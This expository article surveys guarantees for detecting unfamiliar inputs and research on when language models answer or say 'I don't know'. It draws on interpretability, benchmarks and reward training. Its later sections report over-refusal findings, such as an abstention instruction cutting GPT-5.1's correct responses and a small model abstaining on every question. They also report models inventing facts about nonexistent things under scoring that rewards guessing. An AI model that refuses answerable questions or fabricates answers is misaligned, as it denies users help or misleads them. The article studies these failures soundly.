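Suppose known images fill the whole space except for two images, x and y. The unknown inputs could all be x, or they could all be y. A rule that refuses only x is perfect in the first case, and one that refuses only y is perfect in the second. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learner that succeeds in both needs a rule that refuses both x and y. By the same argument, as a third image is added, then a fourth, the learner eventually needs a separate rule for every set of images that might be unknown.

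Specifying one of these rules takes about one bit for each possible input, as much as storing an arbitrary list of unknown inputs. For images of 20 black-or-white pixels, the network would need at least 32,768 weights of 32 bits each, which is practical. For the digit reader, it would need about 2⁶²⁶⁷ weights. So even when the input space is finite, a system can have a guarantee without further assumptions only if it is large enough to store the whole list.

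### Assumptions that are enough

One way to get a guarantee is to assume that the known inputs follow one of a short list of distributions. Suppose a bank knows that its forms come from one of five countries and has an exact model of the handwriting in each. Fang and colleagues prove that, in a bounded input space, detection is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each country, the learner's family of rules must contain a single rule that does almost as well as possible both on the known inputs and on every kind of unknown input that could accompany them. The learner then only has to work out which country the forms come from.

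They argue that this fits practice, because researchers design detectors with a finite number of datasets. But a dataset is a sample that infinitely many distributions could have produced. The compatibility condition also assumes much of what a builder would like to prove, since it requires that one good rule exist for all the unknown inputs that might arrive.

A different result allows infinitely many distributions but limits their densities. The input space has a total volume of 1, and an equal mixture of known and unknown inputs must have a density between 1/b and b throughout the space, for some fixed number b. The family must also contain a perfect rule and have a finite Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for several classes.

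Under these limits, no part of the known region is so thinly populated that the training data would probably miss it. If b is 4, known inputs have a density of at least 0.5 wherever they occur. A kind of digit that fills 2% of the space must then make up at least 1% of all digits, so the chance that 1,000 training images include none of that kind is about 0.004%. The learner can safely treat an empty region of that size as unknown.

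A learner could limit how many unknown inputs it accepts by choosing the rule that accepts the smallest volume among those that accept all the training digits. If this rule wrongly rejects 0.1% of digits, and the density of digits is at least 0.5, the rejected digits fill at most 0.2% of the space. The rule accepts no more volume than the true known region has, so outside that region it can accept at most 0.2% of the space. The density of unknown inputs is at most 8, so the rule accepts at most 1.6% of them. This is the best justification for the volume penalty discussed earlier, but it is weak for raw images, because digits fill so little of the pixel space that b, the upper bound on density, would have to be extremely large.

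The third assumption is a gap of more than some distance τ between every unknown input and the known region. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an unknown one, and it refuses fewer known inputs as the examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds under this assumption if the input space is compact, which for lists of real numbers means closed and bounded. A finite number of small balls can then cover the space, and the detector works once it has an example from nearly every ball that known inputs often fall in. The number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the number of stored examples of unknown inputs did. The assumption also fails when a known input and an unknown one can be identical, as a capital O and a zero can be.

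Garov and Chaudhuri derive several guarantees from one cautious principle, which is to accept an input only if it could not be unknown in any domain that fits the sample. If the known region is convex, for example, everything on a straight line between two known inputs is also known. The learner can then accept the smallest convex shape that contains its examples. Their results for separated inputs are:

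| Further assumption | Does the learner eventually succeed? | Can the builder fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| A smooth density for the known or the unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| A convex known region (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
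| A convex known region and a density for the known inputs | Yes | No |

A polygon with a million corners illustrates the bottom row. If nearly all the known inputs lie close to its corners, a shape drawn around 1,000 of them leaves out almost every corner. The polygon could have more corners than any sample size chosen in advance. Convexity is also a poor assumption for pixels, since the average of a 1 that leans left and a 1 that leans right looks like a faint X.

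### Learning by asking

The theorems so far concern a learner that studies some examples and then commits to a rule. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which inputs arrive one at a time, in any order, and an opponent may choose them. For each input, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it learns the right answer. The aim is to limit the number of times it says "I don't know" while allowing no wrong answers, apart from a small chance that the whole process fails.

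A learner that only memorises what it is told outputs "I don't know" at most once for each possible input. If it has a finite list of candidate rules, it can instead answer whenever all the remaining rules agree. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and discards the rules that turn out to be wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules gives that output at most 1,023 times. A learner that is allowed mistakes could follow the majority of the remaining rules. It would make at most 10 mistakes, because each one would remove at least half of those rules.

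With infinitely many inputs and rules, neither method has a finite limit. Suppose the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval on a line and "no" outside it. Even if the first million inputs all turn out to be "no", a tiny interval could lie between any two of them, so the learner still has to say "I don't know" to the next new input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that even intervals are impossible to learn in this setting.

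### Using unlabelled test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner see a batch of test inputs, without their labels, before it decides which ones to refuse. A bank could do this by processing each day's cheques overnight.

PQ learning is named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It has to keep both the rate of wrong answers on Q and the rate of refusals on P low. It can't guarantee few refusals on Q, because Q might consist entirely of inputs unlike those in P. But the refusal rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If 30% of the test images are letters, which never appear in training, and the rest are distributed like the training images,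 the distance is 0.3.

The method can handle intervals. Suppose all the training examples are "no", so the true interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. The learner refuses any gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "no" everywhere else. It makes no mistakes if the true interval is in a refused gap, and at most k if it is in an accepted one. The learner needs the test inputs to determine which gaps to refuse.

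Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Start by accepting every possible input.
3. Look for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
4. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse all inputs on which they disagree, and go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop.

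To detect unknown images with Rejectron, the builder can train on the question "is this a digit?", with every training image labelled "yes". Suppose h accepts everything, ε is 5%, and the batch contains 900 digits and 100 shoes. The search might find a classifier that accepts all the training digits but refuses the shoes and 20 odd-looking digits. This classifier and h disagree on 12% of the batch, so Rejectron refuses those images. If the next search finds disagreement on only 3%, which is below ε, Rejectron stops.

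The true rule is in the family and agrees with h on the training examples, so it is one of the classifiers that Rejectron's search considers. When Rejectron stops, no such classifier disagrees with h on more than 5% of the test inputs, so h is wrong on at most 5% of them. The refused region can be infinite, but Rejectron only has to store h and the classifiers it found. With ε set to 5%, each round refuses more than 5% of the batch, so there can be at most 20 rounds.

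The search in step 3 can use ordinary training on a dataset that contains many copies of each training example, labelled as h labels them, and one copy of each accepted test input, given the opposite of h's label. Step 3 uses the classifier that best fits this dataset.

If the family were too flexible, it would include a classifier that accepts exactly the training images and nothing else. Rejectron would then refuse the whole batch. The guarantee therefore depends on the family's VC dimension, d. With a chance of failure of at most δ, the refusal rate on P is at most ε and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε, where

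ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, δ = 1% and a million examples of each kind, the formula limits refusals to 3.4% and errors to 6.8%. With 10,000 of each kind, the limits are 29% and 57%. A network with 100,000 weights can have a VC dimension on the order of 100,000 or more, and the formula then gives a limit far above 100% for 60,000 training images.

In PQ learning, the error shrinks with √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Ordinary learning needs only about twice as many, because its error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can do better in general, because for some families and distributions the errors and refusals together are at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

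PQ learning also handles an attack that defeats any detector whose accepted region is fixed in advance. Suppose the digit reader misreads only one image in 1,000. An attacker who finds one such image can submit it 10,000 times, and every answer will be wrong. Rejectron processes the whole batch before choosing what to refuse, and it cannot stop while it still accepts the copies, because the true rule disagrees with h on every one. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows h and the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues tried the attack on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters, and in a separate test mixed capitals into the batch. A simple version of their algorithm that ignores the training labels was accurate on the images it accepted, and most of those it refused were attacks or capitals.

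The error limit covers the whole batch, so it is weak when unknown inputs are rare. If 1% of images are letters and the limit is 6.8%, the reader could accept every letter and still meet the guarantee.

Kalai and Kanade do better by giving each refusal a fixed cost c, as in Chow's rule. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses refusals to minimise the worst loss that any of those rules could cause on the batch. The expected loss is at most

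c × total variation distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 10, n = 1,000,000, c = 0.05 and 1% letters, this comes to about 0.0009. Accepting all the letters would give a loss of 0.01, so here the guarantee does require the reader to refuse most of them. The guarantee avoids the √(d/n) limit because it includes the loss from refusals on the test inputs and does not separately bound refusals on P.

Goldwasser's approach also extends to systems that take many actions in a row. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a system that learns to copy an expert, such as a driver. The system has a record of the expert's actions in one environment, but in a new environment it has only a record of the situations the expert passed through. Their algorithm follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and stops as soon as any of several other policies that also fit would act differently.

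A few of these other policies are enough. If someone draws 20 policies at random in the same way, the chance that a particular one departs from the chosen course before the other 19 is at most 5%. An argument from game theory extends this to an expert whose policy wasn't drawn at random. The number of policies needed doesn't depend on the length of the journey, whereas running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would require a number of recorded journeys that grows with H².

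### Refusing a whole batch

Rejectron has to find the best-fitting classifier for difficult artificial datasets, and no fast way to do this is known for many families of classifiers. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make the task easier by letting the learner refuse a whole test distribution. If the learner accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have low error on that distribution. The learner must also accept, with high probability, if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

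One method compares averages in the training and test data. With two features, x and y, it might compare the averages of x, y, x², xy and y². If any average differs too much, it rejects the test batch. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of averages like these. If enough of them match, two polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data.

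Such a learner can be fast for some families when the training features follow a standard distribution. For linear classifiers and Gaussian features, the running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows only with log(1/ε). But Klivans and colleagues also prove that for convex regions, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of features, while ordinary learning needs time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

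These learners are guaranteed to accept a batch only if nothing has changed, so they may reject a whole day's cheques because of a few odd images. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove the odd images first. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test data than it should be. Most of the inputs that give this polynomial extreme values must be outliers, so the algorithm removes them and repeats the search. The resulting learners can accept a batch whose distribution has shifted by an amount proportional to ε. The same technique produced the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features, again for standard training distributions.

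Each guarantee replaces the list of unknown inputs with something else that the builder has to supply or assume:

| Guarantee | What replaces the list | Would it suit the digit reader? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many known distributions | A list of those distributions, with a good rule for each | Only if the builder can describe every source of handwriting |
| Bounded densities | No thinly populated parts of the known region | Not for raw pixels, but perhaps for compressed features |
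| A gap | A minimum distance between known and unknown inputs | For shoes, but not for letters |
| KWIK learning | A short list of rules, and the right answer after each "I don't know" | Clerks could supply the answers, but there are too many rules |
| PQ learning | A batch of test inputs and a family with a low VC dimension | For overnight batches, though the limits are too loose for large networks |
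| Testable learning | A batch of test inputs and a standard training distribution | To detect a new scanner, but not a single shoe |

PQ learning and testable learning usually also assume that the right answer for a given input doesn't change. If a form that took only digits starts to allow letters, a circle can mean the letter O as well as zero, and neither guarantee applies.

### Limits on scores and unlabelled data

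Most detectors in use don't follow any of these algorithms. They compute one score per input, and some adjust themselves as new inputs arrive. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier proof that if different inputs can get the same score, some distributions other than the known one produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A detector that uses only the score therefore refuses inputs from these distributions exactly as often as it refuses known ones.

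For example, a score based on the amount of ink can't detect a batch with more crossed 7s and fewer 8s if the amounts of ink balance out. The distributions in the proof contain only inputs that the known process also produces, in different proportions, so a builder would rarely want to refuse these inputs. Unfamiliar images can also share scores with digits, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

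A detector that learns from unlabelled inputs faces a version of the two-worlds argument. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, works out how much this limits the detector. Suppose a batch of 1,000 images has 855 neat ones and 145 messy ones. The same images could be 950 digits, of which the usual 10% are messy, plus 50 unknown images that look just like messy digits, or they could be 1,000 digits from people who have started to write less neatly.

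Suppose the reader may refuse at most 10% of digits. If all the images are digits, it can refuse only 100 of the 145 messy ones. It has to do the same if 50 of them are unknown, so it catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unknown images on average. In general, if the limit on refusing known inputs is r and unknown inputs make up a share u, the largest share of unknown inputs it can be sure of catching is

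r / (u + r(1 − u)).

Balachandran, an independent researcher, also measured what happens when detectors adjust themselves without labels. One kind stores the inputs that look most suspicious and treats later inputs as unknown if they resemble the stored ones. When a batch contains only known inputs, the detector stores some of those, and similar inputs then look suspicious too. In tests where unknown inputs were rare and arrived in clusters, more than 90% of the examples stored as unknown were known, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Without adjustment, a threshold meant to refuse 10% of known inputs refused 19.4%, because the known inputs had drifted since training.

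Recalibrating the threshold on the new inputs, with an allowance for unknown ones among them, kept refusals within the limit in all 1,695 cases tested. The recalibrated threshold typically caught about two-thirds as many unknown inputs as one chosen with the right labels. One researcher made these measurements, but anyone can check the 69% limit by counting the messy images.

Rejectron doesn't contradict this limit, because it guarantees few refusals only on the old distribution. If people's handwriting gets messier, it may refuse far more than 10% of their digits. Labeling a few images is an easier way around the limit. If 50 of the 145 messy images are unknown and a clerk checks ten at random, the chance that all ten are digits is under 2%.

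## Language models and the answer "I don't know"

A language model receives a text and computes a softmax share for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can already produce the text "I don't know", so unlike the digit reader, it doesn't need an extra output for refusing an input.

Unlike the digit reader, which fails mostly on strange images, a language model can fail on an ordinary question. Its training texts include thousands of questions like "When was Ana Pereira born?", so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would accept this one, even though the texts may not contain the date. To answer "I don't know", the model has to detect that the fact is missing and then assign more probability to the opening of that answer than to the opening of any plausible date.

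### Predicting success before answering

In the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models can predict their own mistakes. To measure P(True), they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. To measure P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they had it estimate from the question alone the probability that it would answer correctly.

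To train P(IK), researchers sample many answers to each question and use the share that are correct as the target. If 6 of 20 answers are correct, the target is 30%. Kadavath and colleagues found that the predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the probabilities were less accurate there. P(IK) also rose when they added a relevant document to the question, which suggests that it reflects whether the answer is available and not only how hard the question looks.

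### Features for known and unknown names

Later work looked inside the network for the source of such predictions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of features, only a few of many active at a time. They sorted the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features responded to names it could recall facts about, and others to names it couldn't.

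The researchers then switched features on artificially to test their effect on the answers. An "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions it could normally answer, and a "known" feature made it invent facts about obscure names. They had found these features in the base model, which had only learned to continue texts. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a signal that already existed.

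*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes some of its answers. In their account, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the "known" features, so the model can answer that he plays basketball. The model has no information about Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stay active and it declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known" features for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

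The same mechanism can fail without interference. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one by other people. Recognising his name had turned off the default, although the model apparently had no reliable information about his papers. These are traces of single examples, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

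This is a default rule that covers every name the model hasn't learned to recognise. One of the "unknown" features responds to countless names, including names nobody has used before, so it can't be a stored list of unknown names. The mistake about Karpathy resembles a Bloom filter accepting an item that nobody stored, but the cause is different. It happens because the model checks the name, while the question is about one particular fact.

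Models also store some specific statements that something is unknown. For example, many texts state that nobody knows where Genghis Khan is buried, so a model can learn this like any other fact.

### The commit-abstain circuit

The default doesn't always prevent invented answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters come to answer or decline. Their unanswerable questions included some with no definitive answer, some about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some that required a document the researchers had removed. For each question, they computed a margin just before the model produced its first token:

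margin = largest logit of a token that begins an answer − largest logit of a token that begins a refusal.

The sign of the margin predicts whether the model will answer (positive) or refuse (negative). This prediction matched what the model then wrote 97.6% of the time.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions they could answer. But the margin still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

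To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component in these models. A dial at 0 switches its component off, and a dial at 1 leaves it unchanged. They first adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the dials towards 1 and, separately, towards 0. Most dials moved as pushed, and the components whose dials resisted were identified as the circuit. They made up 2% to 12% of each model's components.

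Nguyen and colleagues divide the circuit into components that promote answering, which tend to come earlier in the network, and components that promote abstention, which tend to come later. They amplified each kind by up to three times, with these results:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
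| Those that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other by about the same amount, much as moving a threshold would. Stronger amplification, however, almost eliminated needless refusals when applied tenfold to the answering components, while the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were amplified a thousandfold. The researchers conclude that these models often detect a problem but correct for it too late and too weakly.

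In another of their tests, switching off the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often. It changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, and it lowered the AUROC by 0.17. The researchers think this happened because these components carry most of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The dials select components by how much their effects differ between the two kinds of question, so "promotes answering" is a rough label for something closer to "detects that an answer is available".

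The researchers trained a small network to read the circuit's components separately, before the model adds their effects together. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The study covers only questions that can't be answered from the information available, so it doesn't explain why a model gets the wrong date for someone whose birthday is on record.

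### Facts that appear once

A model can also invent answers because its first stage of training makes this statistically likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the error rate of base models that holds even when every training text is true.

They compare producing true texts with recognising them. Let V be the set of plausible true texts and E the set of plausible false ones. Any language model can act as a classifier that labels a text true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Suppose we test this classifier on an equal mix of texts like those in training and random false ones. Then

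model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training texts above the cut-off and the share of the model's own texts above it.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it labels a false text true, the model produces that text with probability above 1/|E|. If it labels true texts false, those texts lie below the cut-off. Suppose they make up 30% of what the training process produces. A calibrated model then produces texts from below the cut-off about 30% of the time. True texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so nearly all of the 30% must be false.

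The limit matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and other people's birthdays don't help to identify the right one. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

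The Good–Turing method uses the facts seen only once in training to estimate how often questions will concern facts that never appeared there. The model could memorise every birthday in its training data and still face the same limit, because the limit comes from the missing facts.

The full formula subtracts three terms from the 20%. The first is δ. The second depends on the number of possible wrong answers and is about 0.5 points for birthdays. The third, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, shrinks as the number of training facts N grows. With a million birthdays, the third term is 11.8 points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is under 8%. With 100 million, the term is 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above 20% at that size, so the guaranteed minimum can't be much higher in general.

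Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this argument, without questions or refusals, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) replaces their condition with a weaker one and argues that, within their framework, a model's false statements and its innovation (roughly, its production of statements that weren't in the training data) are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

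A finished system can still avoid inventing answers. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and return "I don't know" for everything else. It would make no errors, and Kalai and colleagues point out that it escapes the limit because its δ is large, meaning that it returns "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in its training texts. OpenAI, where most of the group worked, gives the same reason for calling hallucinations avoidable in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*. A base model can't easily escape the limit this way, because its training penalises this mismatch with the training texts.

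Abstaining is also the wrong remedy for some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. A related model that spelled out the word step by step got the right answer, 1. The first model had all the information it needed but used a poor method.

### How grading rewards guessing

Later stages of training should teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests give developers little reason to train for this. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer with some made-up content.

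Now suppose a right answer scores +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above 0 only if p is above 75%. With a penalty of L instead of 3, the threshold is L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule on a different scale, and a penalty of 3 corresponds to a refusal cost of c = 0.25.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty, and its best guess on the other 40 is right a quarter of the time. One model guesses on those 40 and the other abstains.

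| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | Score of the guesser | Score of the abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

Real models also show the effect in the top row. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

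They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were leading models in late 2025. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always returned "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

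Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

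The arithmetic behind the scoring argument is hard to dispute, and the argument explains why developers might prefer models that guess. It is less certain how much of today's guessing it explains. Models still answered too often when told the penalty, which suggests that poor estimates of their own accuracy also contribute. Nobody has yet shown that changing the main benchmarks would change the models that companies release.

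### Questions without answers

Researchers test abstention directly by asking questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), covers unknown futures, false premises and missing information, among other cases. It found that fine-tuning a model to reason step by step makes it worse at abstaining.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give a likely reason why language models answer when they should say "I don't know". Training for reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer and assumes that every problem has one. A model trained this way may fill in missing information. One of their example problems asks for x² + y but never defines y.

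Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, test models on things that don't exist. They combined parts of real names into over 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Then they asked models about them and counted every response that didn't abstain as an invention. For invented terms, the results included:

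| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where does it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning effort | 2% | 41% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |

Several models rarely claimed that an invented term existed but often explained it when a question was worded as if it did. They evidently had some of the information needed to abstain but didn't use it, as Nguyen and colleagues also found.

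The rates for "What does it mean?" probably overstate the problem. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin, so a person could reasonably explain the phrase without claiming to have seen it before. The questions about place are a better test, because a nonexistent thing has no place of origin.

Larger models weren't reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter version. Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models made up more explanations, but their results don't show that longer reasoning is the cause. GPT-OSS did better with medium reasoning effort than with low, although they counted only responses in which it reached a final answer.

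A model can also have a low rate of invention because it refuses too much. The models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on common real ones too. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 11 included false claims about related things.

### Searching and comparing answers

A model with a search tool can look up what it doesn't know. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay, the models correctly abstained about 54% of the time without search and 48% with it.

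Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average. The benefit of searching is therefore much better supported than the harm, at least for larger models.

Search helped models abstain when the results included evidence that the question had no answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained when asked about invented names, probably because the search found nothing. An empty result is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist if it might have no web page anyway, such as a village festival.

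Another approach compares several answers to the same question. Token probabilities are a poor guide to a model's uncertainty because one fact can be worded in many ways. "4 July" and "the fourth of July" split the probability between them even if the model always gives the same date. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If ten answers all mean 4 July, the entropy is zero. If six mean 4 July and four mean 9 May, it is 0.97 bits.

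Checking whether repeated answers agree works best when a model that lacks a fact makes up a different answer each time. It works badly on questions that nobody could answer. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model. One likely reason is that a model can make the same false assumption in every sample. Another is that ten refusals agree as much as ten right answers do, so a method that treats agreement as a reason to answer would misjudge refusals, which are the model's best responses to these questions.

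A model can also give the same answer every time because it remembers it from training, even when the builder wants answers based on a document. For example, if a document about a company doesn't mention its chief executive, the model may name the one from its training data. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names in the question and the document with invented ones and asks again. An answer based on the document should change to match the new names. If it doesn't, the system abstains.

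They compared this with simply instructing the model to abstain when appropriate. The instruction had very uneven effects on GPT-5.1:

| Test | Method | Abstained | Correct, including correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | Plain question | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| | Instruction to abstain | 2.0% | 91.4% |
| | Replaced names | 0.3% | 93.9% |
| Claims to check against evidence (FEVER) | Plain question | 32.1% | 62.6% |
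| | Instruction to abstain | 84.3% | 40.0% |
| | Replaced names | 34.9% | 65.5% |

The instruction made the model refuse so often on the claims that it lost more than a third of its correct responses. Replacing names avoided this but improved accuracy by only about three points. Replacing names also requires several extra runs of the model, and it suits questions about people, places and organisations better than questions about subjects like arithmetic.

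### Rewarding abstention

Training can build the scoring rule into the model. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scored +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" a reward r that they varied. Answering then pays if p − (1 − p) is greater than r, which means that

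p > (1 + r)/2.

They trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an option to abstain:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

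The results follow the formula closely. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 gives no reason to abstain. The model never abstained at that reward.

Before training, with no option to abstain, the model got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. A reward of 0.3 therefore removed about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 20 right ones. That is better than abstaining at random on 41% of the questions, which would have removed 13 wrong answers and 28 right ones. With only about 100 test questions, all these figures could easily be off by several points.

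If the reward for abstaining is too large, a model can stop answering altogether. The researchers gave the same training to a weaker model, Granite-3.3-2B, which got 46.8% right before training. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 78% of the questions. For every 100 questions, it gave 21 answers, 15 of them right. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question, even though answering with that same accuracy would have scored an average of about 0.43 per answer, more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

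On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite never learned to abstain. It had hardly ever declined one before training, so there were almost no refusals to reward. When Jha and colleagues trained it on examples that included "I don't know" before applying reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

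To discourage needless refusals, Liang and colleagues mixed answerable and unanswerable problems and rewarded responses to them differently. On an answerable problem, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable problem, an answer scores 0, a refusal 0.3, and a refusal that correctly explains what is missing 1. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model declined unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems and still did well on answerable ones.

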